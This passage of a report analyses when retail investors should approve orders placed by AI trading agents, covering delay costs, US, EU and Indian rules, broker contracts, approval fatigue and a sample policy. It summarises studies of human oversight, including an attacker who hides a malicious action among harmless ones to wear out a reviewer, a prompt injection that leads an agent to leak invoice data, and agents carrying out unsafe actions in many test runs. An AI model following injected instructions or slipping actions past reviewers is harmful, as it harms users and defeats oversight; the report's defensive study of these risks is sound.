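
or $30 on an order for $10,000.

| Wait for approval | Typical price move | On a $10,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1% | $10 |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | $30 |
| 1 hour | 0.7% | $74 |
| 1 trading day | 1.9% | $189 |
| 5 trading days | 4.2% | $423 |

The last row roughly corresponds to the seven days that a draft lasted in Inskip's test at Interactive Brokers. The formula is only a guide, because prices move more around the market open and company announcements than at quiet times.

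These amounts measure risk, not expected loss. The price is about as likely to fall as to rise during the wait, so a buyer gains about as often as they lose. Shares tend to rise over time, but if this one has an expected return of 8 per cent a year, a ten-minute delay loses the buyer an average of about 8 cents on a $10,000 order. Over a hundred such orders, the expected loss is about $8, although luck could easily make the result $300 better or worse.

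Waiting for approval loses money on average when the trade depends on speed. Suppose an agent places a $10,000 buy order on news that should raise the price by 1 per cent, and half of that rise happens in the first ten minutes. A customer who takes ten minutes to approve the order then loses $50 on average. If the agent can act on news before other traders do, waiting for approval of each order removes that advantage. Few retail customers are likely to have such an agent, because they compete with professional firms that trade much faster.

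A limit price caps what the delay can cost, but the order may not fill. Suppose the share costs $40 when the agent drafts the order. With a limit of $40.12, 0.3 per cent higher, the customer pays at most about $30 more on a $10,000 purchase. After ten minutes, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the price has risen above the limit, in which case the order must wait for it to fall back. With a limit of exactly $40, the chance is about 50 per cent.

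The orders that don't fill are the ones where the price rose, so a customer with a tight limit misses some of the agent's best ideas and still buys the shares that fell. For a long-term investor, a slightly looser limit is usually worth the extra few dollars.

### Orders that cannot wait

A delay is most dangerous for a sale meant to limit a loss. Suppose the earlier customer, who owns 500 shares and wants to sell if the price falls to $36, has no standing order with the broker. If the agent watches the price and drafts the sale when it reaches $36, the draft might arrive while the customer is asleep or in a meeting.

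By then the share price is probably moving more than usual. If its volatility has risen to 90 per cent, this $18,000 holding would typically gain or lose about $400 in an hour and about $1,000 in a day. The price might also recover, so the average cost of waiting could still be small. But the customer wanted to sell because they could not afford a large loss, and the delay exposes them to one. A customer who borrowed to buy the shares is worse off, because the broker may sell them at a bad time.

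The customer can avoid this delay by approving the standing order (a stop order) in advance, when there is time to read it calmly. This doesn't guarantee the price. If bad news comes out overnight and the share opens at $30, the order sells at around $30.

### Switching off the size warning

Some automated traders turn off a confirmation because it holds up their orders. TradersPost, a service that sends automated orders to brokers, explains how to do this in its guide *Interactive Brokers*. By default, Interactive Brokers asks for confirmation of some orders, such as those worth more than $100,000. TradersPost tells customers they can enter zero in all the precautionary fields in the broker's trading software to stop these messages for orders sent through its connection.

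TradersPost adds that Interactive Brokers recommends this. Customers should check the broker's own documentation before relying on that claim, because it is second-hand and TradersPost's service works better when nothing interrupts its orders. The instructions also apply to TradersPost's connection, not the one for AI agents, where the standard integration holds every order as a draft regardless of size.

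Traders who regularly place orders above $100,000 have a reasonable argument for switching the warning off, because their automated system may trade when nobody is there to answer and they could miss trades they wanted. But an unanswered warning works almost like a hard limit, which is useful if the order is a mistake.

A customer who normally trades $5,000 at a time gains almost nothing by turning off the size warning. It would appear only if an order were at least twenty times too large, which is when the customer would most want to stop it. Someone who does need to place larger orders could try raising the threshold to just above their largest normal trade instead of setting it to zero, and should review it later. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after a sharp price move. Staff raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent when markets became volatile in March 2020,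 and nobody reviewed it until after the $444 billion mistake more than two years later.

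## What do the rules require, and who bears the loss?

No securities rule in the United States, the European Union or India appears to require customers to approve each order their own agent places. The rules mostly require firms to set limits and keep records. The brokers' contracts leave nearly all the loss from a bad order with the customer, whether or not the customer approved it.

### Limits that the broker must control itself

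The main American rule on checking orders before they reach the market is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, according to the definitions in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. Since 2011 these brokers have had to run controls designed to reject an order if it

- would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance for the customer or the broker
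- falls outside appropriate limits on price or size
- looks like a duplicate

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to keep their risk management controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. An approval prompt in Claude or a cap in a settings file on the customer's computer therefore doesn't count. Neither does the customer's own click, because the customer decides what to press. A broker may add a confirmation gate, but using one instead of limits would break the rule.

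The rule would probably not have stopped the order for 1,000 shares. Its financial controls are meant to limit the broker's exposure, and a customer with $40,000 in cash creates very little. Mondaq notes that brokers may choose limits that suit their business, so those serving retail customers will likely have different controls from those serving professional trading firms. But many retail customers place $40,000 orders, and the rule doesn't require a broker to find out that this one never spends more than $1,000.

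The rule fits duplicate orders more closely, because an agent that resends an order after a timeout produces exactly what the rule describes. But a customer may want two purchases of 25 shares a minute apart, so a reasonable filter could let both through. A retail broker that passes its orders to a larger trading firm may also leave some of these checks to that firm, which sees the order but not what the customer asked for.

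### Does an agent have discretion over the account?

In one situation, when a broker trades at its own discretion for a customer, US rules require someone at the brokerage to approve each order. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, allows a firm or its registered representative to trade this way only if the customer has authorised a named person in writing and the firm has accepted the account. As FINRA explained when describing the rule's predecessor, the firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often. The approval can come after the trade, as long as it is prompt.

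The rule exempts an order if the customer has specified the security and the amount and left only the time or price open. "Buy 25 shares of this company today at a good price" would qualify, but "build me a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers" would not.

The rule binds brokerage firms and their staff, so neither request extends it to a third-party agent like Claude, which the customer chose. In 2015 FINRA proposed a rewrite whose title covered transactions "by Persons Other Than the Customer", according to a comment letter from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. The current rule keeps the narrower wording.

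A broker's own agent is a harder case. If Robinhood's in-app agent picks five companies and buys their shares, a customer could argue that Robinhood exercised discretion, because it supplied both the account and the software that made the choice. Public's agreement counters this argument by calling every transaction "self-directed". That description fits an instruction to buy $100 of one fund every Friday better than an instruction to buy whatever tops a ranking that month. The rule on discretionary trading would also be hard to apply to an AI model, because it requires the customer to authorise a "stated individual" and a model is not an individual.

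LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says it is also unresolved whether an autonomous system that recommends or places trades is giving investment advice. If it is, the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The lawyers expect the SEC to settle this case by case through enforcement.

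In April, SEC staff set out when software that helps people prepare transactions in crypto securities can avoid registering as a broker. The relief does not cover software that recommends investments or takes or routes orders, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). An agent that suggests a share and then sends the order arguably does both, and the statement does not apply to ordinary shares.

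### What American regulators have said about agents

FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, was its first with a separate section on generative AI, *GenAI* (FINRA, 2025). The first agent risk listed there is acting "without human validation and approval". But FINRA asks firms only to consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict what they can reach. It does not say that a human should be in the loop for share orders.

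A month later, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* the agents that member firms had told FINRA's staff about. These included agents that execute trades "with varying levels of human oversight", but Ruppert did not say what level is right. The post concerns agents that the firms themselves use, and it states that it creates no new requirements.

In its oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December, FINRA suggests more specific safeguards, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and "no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems", as Almazora (2026) puts it in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The last safeguard probably refers to agents that a firm runs for its own work. If it also covered customers' agents, it would rule out a product that seven American brokers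 already sell. On the likelier reading, brokers would keep their own agents out of trading systems that customers' agents send orders into every day.

The SEC has said less, though its chairman told an AI conference in the spring that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). That principle covers Robinhood's in-app agent fairly well. It is less helpful when the broker provides the account, an AI company provides the agent and the customer connects the two, because each of the three could deny having deployed the agent.

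On 23 June, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC about this gap in a set of 13 questions, requesting answers by 31 July (Rep. Bill Foster (2026)). Two of the questions directly concern confirmation gates. The fifth is whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, "trade approval procedures", transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. The sixth is whether a customer's choice to use a third-party agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including supervision, record-keeping and Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to put retail customers' interests first when making recommendations.

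The SEC does not appear to have answered publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no reply by 13 August, and none seems to have become public by early December. As the blog notes, agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never, so we can infer little from the silence about what the SEC thinks.

The SEC has not announced a rule on customers' agents since then either. Its examination priorities for the coming year, released in October, treat AI prominently as a source of cyberattacks (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). On 9 November it held a roundtable on AI and machine-readable data, with one panel on how the market uses the technology and another on its risks and costs (Alois, 2026, *SEC And AI*). Around that event the chairman stressed that AI depends on the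 quality of its data (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*), but an agent with good data can still misread $1,000 as 1,000 shares.

### In Europe, confirming a trade changes the service

European regulators have already had to decide the legal effect of a customer's confirmation in copy trading, a service in which a customer's account repeats another investor's trades. In a 2023 briefing to national supervisors, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that a firm is generally providing portfolio management if the account copies trades without any action by the customer. If the customer has to approve each trade first, the firm is not providing portfolio management, because the customer makes the final decision. The firm may still be giving investment advice, or it may only be passing on orders.

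A portfolio manager needs authorisation to provide that service and must check that its trades suit the customer's finances, knowledge and goals. An adviser must make a similar check on its recommendations. A firm that only carries out orders has much lighter duties to the customer, so adding a confirmation step can reduce what the firm must do.

A broker's own agent that picks shares for a customer and buys them without asking closely resembles automatic copy trading. The comparison is weaker for a third-party agent, because the broker can argue that it only carries out orders and that the AI company never accepted a mandate to manage anyone's money. ESMA's briefing doesn't settle that case.

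Like the American market access rule, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading rely on limits. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its systems, notify its regulator, cap the value and volume of each order, and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

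That last control would suit an agent with standing authority. If the agent had misread "$100" as 100 shares, a limit of five repetitions would stop it at the sixth purchase, and a person would have to review the orders only once. But these duties apply to investment firms, not to private customers who use agents.

The EU's AI Act has a rule relevant to approval fatigue, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to a retail trading agent. Article 14 requires developers to design AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In finance, that category covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. The Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

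### India puts the broker in charge of the software

India has gone further than either in writing rules for private investors who trade by algorithm. In a February 2025 circular, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) required brokers to identify everyone who connects software to their trading interface, accept connections only from approved internet addresses, and use two-factor authentication. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier issued by the exchange. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges, so an investor whose agent places three orders a day would not have to register it.

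Commercial algorithms face stricter conditions. If users cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. This rule would probably apply to a trading agent built on a large language model, since even its developer cannot fully explain its choices.

None of this requires customers to approve individual orders, but the circular does address responsibility in a way that American rules do not. When an outside company's algorithm uses the broker's interface, SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the company as its agent in the legal sense, and makes the broker responsible for handling investors' complaints. An Indian broker would struggle to adopt Robinhood's position that it doesn't supervise or monitor the software. Interactive Brokers offers no AI integration in India and doesn't say why, but these rules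 are a plausible reason.

### What the contracts say about losses

The American brokers' terms differ in wording much more than in result.

| Broker | Orders the customer approves | Orders the agent places alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer assumes all risk | The customer assumes all risk |
| Interactive Brokers | The customer must check the draft, correct it and decide whether to submit it | The customer keeps responsibility for all trading |
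| Public, Agentic Brokerage | The customer is solely responsible for checking the strategy before activating it | The customer must review completed trades and stop the agent if it goes wrong |
| tastytrade | The customer is responsible for all orders | The customer is responsible for all orders, including unattended trading |

tastytrade is the most direct, since it makes no distinction between orders the customer confirms and orders an automated system places. Interactive Brokers accepts a larger role in preventing mistakes, since it restricts what an autonomous agent can trade and how fast. It still makes the customer responsible for every order the account submits, and warns that agents may place orders the customer did not intend.

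Public protects itself the most. Its agreement excludes liability for any damages related to "Content", which includes the AI's interpretations and confirmations. If Public's AI turned "$100" into 100 shares and showed this on the confirmation screen, the exclusion would cover the error. For other damages, Public limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which could be nothing. Customers also agree to cover Public's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of the service.

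These terms can't remove every duty. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules, so no agreement can excuse a broker from the market access rule. Public's limits apply only as far as the law permits. In the EU, unfair terms in a standard consumer contract do not bind the consumer. But a breach of a regulator's rule doesn't automatically entitle the customer to compensation. Someone who lost $390 on the mistaken order would probably spend more than that proving the broker at fault.

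### Whom does an approval click protect?

Critics of approval steps argue that the customer's approval protects the broker more than the customer. The customer may approve an order without reading it, and the broker can then cite the approval. This is Green's criticism of human oversight in government, applied to a private contract.

The argument has some force because a customer who never saw an order can at least claim not to have wanted it, and approval weakens that claim. In Europe, approval may also relieve the firm of the duty to check whether a trade suits the customer.

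But the contracts above already leave the loss with the customer, so there may be little left for the click to take away. A simple model shows when the critics are right. Suppose a mistaken order costs L. Let q be the chance that the customer could recover the loss from the broker if nobody had approved the order, and D the chance that a customer at a confirmation gate would stop it. Assume the worst for the customer, which is that approving an order gives up any claim. The average losses from each mistaken order are then

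| | Customer's loss | Broker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | (1 − q)L | qL |
| Gate | (1 − D)L | 0 |

The gate saves the customer (D − q)L and the broker qL. The customer gains whenever D > q, and the broker gains more than the customer whenever q > D/2.

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The gate still helps a customer who is equally inattentive if the chance of recovering the money, q, is below 13.6 per cent, but the broker benefits more than the customer if q is above 6.8 per cent. For a customer who stops 80 per cent of mistakes, the broker benefits more only if q is above 40 per cent. So the critics are most likely to be right about customers who have stopped reading the approval requests.

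Under terms like these, q is probably close to zero for an ordinary mistake by a third-party agent. In that case, even a user who reads confirmation prompts poorly benefits from being asked, leaving aside the time it takes.

The case changes when the broker is at fault, for example when its ticket shows 25 shares but its system sends an order for 1,000. The customer can't detect this, so D is zero, and without a gate they might have a strong claim. The click should count as consent only to what the ticket displayed, because if it covered whatever the broker sent, the gate would leave the customer worse off. A saved copy of the ticket would then help the customer by proving that they agreed to 25 shares.

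The broker has no record of an approval given in Claude. If the draft order instead waits at the broker for approval, the broker can keep a much better record, including when the draft arrived, what the customer changed and which drafts they refused. Refusals are useful evidence in a dispute because they show that the customer was reading the drafts.

American record-keeping rules don't guarantee this trail. Brokers must record an order's terms and times, note if a customer entered it electronically, and mark it if they placed it under their own discretionary authority. The rules don't require a separate mark for an order from software the customer chose, so the record may look as though the customer typed it in.

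### Does a click make an order manual?

How an order is labelled can also depend on whether a person clicks to approve it. Interactive Brokers asks customers who use its programming interface (API) to declare how they submit orders. Its *Automation and Software Disclosure* offers three choices: the customer doesn't use the interface, manually approves some or all messages ("e.g by clicking a button"), or has an automated system generate and submit some or all of them. Customers who choose the third must also name the software and the person or team in charge of submitting orders.

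Under this form, an order that software wrote and a person approved counts as manually approved, even if the person looked at it for one second. Interactive Brokers wrote the form for the API and doesn't explain in it how it applies to agents connected through MCP. In the standard integration, customers submit the agent's drafts from the broker's own platform, so those orders may look even more like manual orders.

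European law counts human intervention as limited whenever an automated system uses preset parameters to make decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A final approval click wouldn't change that if software had already chosen the share and the quantity. Whether a language model follows "preset parameters" is less certain, because the same request can produce different orders on different days.

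A "manual" label could mislead regulators as well as courts. The House members also asked the SEC whether agents trained on similar data might all buy or sell at once and make prices swing more. If thousands of customers each approved the same suggestion within a few minutes, data that recorded only their clicks would make the orders look like independent decisions.

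## Which orders should need approval, and who should enforce it?

An order should need approval when the loss that a check is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the check. A gate therefore pays when

p × D × L > c

where p is the chance that the order is wrong, D is the detection rate, L is the loss avoided by stopping a wrong order, and c is the cost of review and delay. That cost includes sound orders that the customer rejects by mistake.

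Suppose p is 1 per cent, D is 50 per cent and L is $400, about what the order for 1,000 shares cost after a small fall in the price. Approval is then worth

0.01 × 0.5 × $400 = $2

per order. At $30 an hour, $2 pays for four minutes of the customer's time, so a ten-second check is easily worthwhile. If a mistake would cost only $10, approval is worth 5 cents, and a ten-second check costs about 8.

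The $400 is a rough dollar value for a risk that the customer never wanted. It is not an average loss, because the surplus shares could also have risen. Waiting for approval also exposes the customer to price moves, but on $1,000 of shares rather than $40,000.

### When more approvals stop fewer mistakes

The rule treats each order separately, but the detection rate depends on how many other requests the customer has to read. This table uses invented detection rates and keeps p at 1 per cent and L at $400.

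| Requests a day | Detection rate | Mistakes stopped in 100 days | Value of each approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | $2.00 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | $1.60 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | $0.80 |
| 100 | 8% | 8 | $0.32 |

A customer who gets 100 requests a day will stop fewer mistakes than one who gets 50 only if the detection rate falls by more than half when the number of requests doubles. Measured declines can be much smaller. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites mammogram readings in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they found, fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings.

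Requiring approval for every order can be a mistake even if attention declines more gently, because harmless requests use it up before an important one arrives. Suppose an agent proposes 100 orders a day in random sequence, and 1 per cent are wrong. A mistake costs $400 on ten of the orders and $2 on the other ninety. Suppose too that the customer's attention declines as it did for the students who reviewed app permissions for three weeks.

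If only the ten large orders need approval, the customer catches about 88 per cent of the mistakes in them, which saves $35 a day on average. If all 100 need approval, the customer catches an average of 66 per cent, and the saving drops to about $27. The customer stops more mistakes in total, but most of the extra ones are worth $2 each, and reading the orders takes ten times as long.

### Oversight as a limited capacity

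Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this problem for coding agents in June. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets steadily worse. After n reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

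A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half after 50, and only one in five from 65 onwards. A lower threshold lets less danger past the software but gives the reviewer more work, so the reviewer misses more. Turan looked for the threshold that let the least danger through overall.

The test used 125 actions, such as deleting files or installing software, which Turan had labelled by hand. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and an AI model scored the rest.

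| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

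Much of this rests on simulation. The list of actions and the AI's risk scores are real, but no person reviewed anything. Turan chose the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. The radiologists' decline was far less steep than that curve, and with a decline like theirs, sending nearly everything to the reviewer would probably have worked best.

The percentages also don't carry over to trading. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so unsurprisingly the best share to review was also about two-thirds. If one order in a hundred is wrong, the best share could be much smaller. For a customer who places three orders a week, the best share could be all of them, because they never get near the limit of their attention.

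### Approving a consequence instead of a step

A customer who reads every ticket carefully can still miss a mistake that no single ticket shows. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless.

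The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a proposed approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and what that action would do in combination with earlier steps. Each statement links to its supporting records, which a separate monitor keeps so that the screen doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

In the user study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. Besides the bare prompt and the ledger, the study tested two intermediate screens, a prompt with the exact details and a full log in time order. People approved 43 per cent of unsafe requests with the detailed prompt, 33 per cent with the log and 24 per cent with the ledger. The log and the ledger contained the same facts. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended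 on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

The monitor also reduced unsafe actions without a person involved. In a separate test with two AI models, agents carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the monitor could block these actions, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but the agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

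Small orders can add up in the same way as the steps in the invoice example. Suppose a customer with $5,000 requires approval only for orders above $500, and the agent buys $450 of the same company ten times. No order needs approval, but the customer ends up with 90 per cent of the account in one share. To prevent this, the broker can check the position that each order would create:

(H + O + V) / A ≤ limit

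H is the value already held, O is the value of open purchases and waiting drafts, V is the value of the new order and A is the value of the account. With a limit of 25 per cent, the broker would stop the third purchase.

A broker can check this more reliably than a monitor can trace a file's contents, because holdings are numbers in the broker's own records. General-purpose software has to infer what a tool does. When Yan tested a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences, a rule meant to block one kind of action failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

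Even with a limit on purchases of each company's shares, an agent could buy shares in ten companies that would all fall together, so the account also needs a limit on total purchases. Dakota, a payments company, applies the same logic to agents that pay bills. A customer can add a new payee to an agent's permission only if the permission has an overall spending limit, because each new payee would otherwise raise the total the agent can spend.

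### Orders, exceptions, plans and strategies

Customers don't have to approve orders one at a time.

| What the customer approves | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | A few large or unusual trades | Attention falls as requests increase |
| Exceptions | Frequent routine trades | The customer never sees a mistake that counts as routine |
| A batch or plan | Rebalancing several holdings | One bad order can hide among good ones |
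| A strategy, once | Regular purchases of a fixed amount | A mistake repeats until someone notices |

Requiring approval only for exceptional orders saves the most attention for each mistake missed, provided a fixed rule identifies those orders. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control. None of the 21 proposed systems combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI. Combining all three should be easier at a broker, because a rule such as "no order above $1,500" is simple to write and software can check it exactly.

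Asking the customer to approve orders in a batch is the best way to show their combined effect. If an agent proposes ten trades to rebalance an account, one screen can show each holding's share before and after, and the customer can remove any trade that looks wrong. Reviewing a plan is harder when the customer has to judge the reasoning behind it. In a study by He, involving users helped them repair flawed plans, but it also took a lot of mental effort and sometimes made plans worse.

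An earlier check can also help. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled the trade-off between time spent on checks and time spent redoing work after an error. In a study with 48 people, checks placed according to the model cut the total time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The model assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which is true of research but not of a filled order, so the last check has to come before the order goes out. An additional check after the research might have caught Claude's mistake with the oil-fund options, where the ticket showed the expiry date but not the faulty reason for choosing it.

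### Signed permission in advance

When a customer approves a strategy once, someone has to record the approval and check later orders against it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, does this for purchases. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. A FIDO working group is using AP2 and a framework from Mastercard to develop specifications for agent purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

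AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers two situations. If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase. If they are not, they sign conditions in advance, known as an open mandate:

1. The agent drafts the conditions.
2. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows them to the user. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and signs.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase and signs a second mandate for that purchase with its own key.
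4. The seller and the payment provider use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the signed conditions.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for the amount, a list of payees, a date window and a maximum number of uses. There can also be a budget, which the new purchase must satisfy:

amount already spent + new amount ≤ budget

Someone has to keep the running total for this to work. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the seller or payment provider can bring the user back to approve the final purchase if the conditions leave a case unresolved.

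AP2 doesn't cover share orders, but it allows new types of condition, so a broker could adapt it. A mandate to buy $100 of one fund each month could limit the agent to that fund, to orders between $90 and $110, and to 12 purchases totalling at most $1,200 before an expiry date. If the agent later misread $100 as 100 shares at $40, the broker's software would refuse the $4,000 order. The mandate would not help if the agent had made the mistake while drafting the conditions and the customer had signed them without reading them.

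Signed mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute, but their value depends on who signed. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key in place of the user's. Such a signature proves only that the provider vouched for the approval. A mandate to trade shares should carry the customer's signature.

### Who should enforce what?

The broker should enforce limits and hold any order that falls outside them, because it can apply the same rules to every route into the account. The strongest objection to relying on the broker is that it doesn't know what the customer asked for, so an order for $1,000 of the wrong company's stock could pass every limit. That justifies another check, but the client still isn't a better place for limits, because a customer can connect a second client that ignores them.

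The AI client is better placed than the broker to provide context. It has the conversation, so it can show "buy $1,000 of this company" beside the proposed order, and it can let price lookups run without a prompt. But the company supplying the agent would also be supplying the check on it. If the agent writes the summary that the customer reads, one misunderstanding can make both the order and the summary wrong, so the client should quote the customer's own words from its records. If the broker will ask for approval anyway, the client shouldn't ask as well, because a second prompt for the same order takes up the customer's attention and adds little. The client's prompt is still worth keeping if the broker has no gate.

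The user should be free to skip approval for small trades that are cheap to reverse, in a separate account with a fixed amount of money. The strongest objection is that small costs accumulate. Suppose an agent moves the whole account from one share to another every trading day, at a cost of 0.1 per cent each time. After 250 days the account has lost

1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22 per cent

even if the agent's choices are no worse than average. Approving every trade would be a poor remedy, because few people would read 250 similar tickets with care. A limit on the number of trades would work better.

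### Who gains when customers skip approval?

Brokers usually earn more when customers trade more, and AI companies earn more when customers use their models more. A strategy that waits until morning for approval produces less trading and less model use. Roberts reports that Robinhood is offering one of its cheaper models free until the end of the year and charging the standard per-token rate for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents (a token is the unit of text that AI companies bill for). Robinhood expects the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but an agent that does research all night could cost much more.

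By late September, agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is almost 200 times per account across just over 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes data requests as well as trades. Even so, an approval step could slow down a lot of activity.

These incentives are a reason to let customers set their own limits, and to make lowering a limit easier than raising it. A broker could also charge a flat fee for agent trading, so that it earned nothing from extra trades. The incentives don't prove that any company has weakened its gate on purpose. Robinhood turned approvals on by default for its own agents, although it might earn more with them off.

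### May customers waive approval?

A competent adult can already buy a volatile share by hand in seconds, so it would be odd to forbid the same person to skip the approval prompt for a $50 fund purchase. Turan accepts that people may delegate decisions to software if they consent, can withdraw that consent, and limit it to particular categories.

The main difficulty is that a customer who waives approval may not be giving informed consent. No broker has published how often agents get orders wrong or how many mistakes customers catch, so the customer can't estimate the risk. A firm cap on losses largely solves this, because nearly everyone understands "you could lose this $500", even though few people can judge what a 1 per cent error rate would cost them. The argument for allowing a waiver is much weaker in an account with borrowing, where losses can exceed the deposit. Customers also can't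 waive the limits that a broker must keep to protect itself and the market.

### A policy for a $5,000 account

This policy is for a long-term investor who places a few orders a month. It puts $500 in a separate account where the agent can trade without approval and keeps $4,500 in the main account.

| Activity | Rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up prices and balances, running previews | No approval | AI client |
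| Trades in the separate account | No approval for orders up to $100, with at most five orders and $200 of purchases a day | Broker |
| Other orders in the main account | The agent drafts the order and the customer submits it in the broker's app by the end of the day | Broker |
| Large orders | Refuse any agent order above $1,500 | Broker |
| Concentrated positions | Refuse any agent purchase that would take one company above 25% of the $5,000, counting both accounts and waiting drafts | Broker |
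| Options, borrowing, short selling and withdrawals | Refuse | Broker |
| Monthly purchase of an index fund | One signed permission for 12 purchases of $100, ending after a year | Broker |
| Cancellations | The agent may cancel its own orders; others need approval | Broker |
| Changes to these rules | Tighter limits apply at once; looser ones need a fresh login and a 24-hour wait | Broker |
| Emergency stop | Agent trading stops if the separate account falls to $400 or the broker refuses three orders in a day | Broker |
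| Monthly review | Compare the agent's orders with the original requests | Customer |

The cost-benefit rule helps to set the $100 threshold. If a check costs 8 cents, p is 1 per cent and D is 50 per cent, approval pays when a mistake would cost more than

$0.08 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $16

If a customer typically loses 2 per cent of a mistaken purchase's value, roughly one day's price move, before selling the shares, approval is worthwhile for orders above $800. If the agent gets one order in twenty wrong, the threshold falls to $160. Since nobody knows the true error rate, $100 is a cautious threshold.

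Now the customer types "buy $1,000 of this company" when its shares cost $40 each. The agent checks the price and runs a preview without asking for approval. It then drafts an order for 25 shares with a limit price of $40.12, so the customer will pay at most $1,003. The client shows the original request. The broker's ticket shows the company's name, the total cost and the resulting position, which is 20 per cent of the customer's money. The customer types the total to confirm it and submits the order, which is the only approval in the whole purchase.

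If the agent writes 1000 in the share field, the broker refuses the $40,000 order, but it would do so even without the policy because the account doesn't hold enough cash. Smaller mistakes are a better test of the policy. In the table, the customer starts with no shares in the company.

| Agent's mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| 37 shares, $1,480 | The broker refuses the order because the position would reach 30% |
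| The correct draft, created twice | The broker refuses the second draft because the position would reach 40% |
| Repeated $80 purchases in the separate account | Two go through, then the daily limit stops the rest |
| 30 shares, $1,200 | Only the customer can stop it |
| 25 shares of the wrong company | Only the customer can stop it |

The last two mistakes stay within every limit, so the customer has to check the total and the company's name. If they miss the extra five shares, a 1 per cent fall costs them $2. If they buy shares in the wrong company, the value of their holding typically rises or falls by about $19 in a day.

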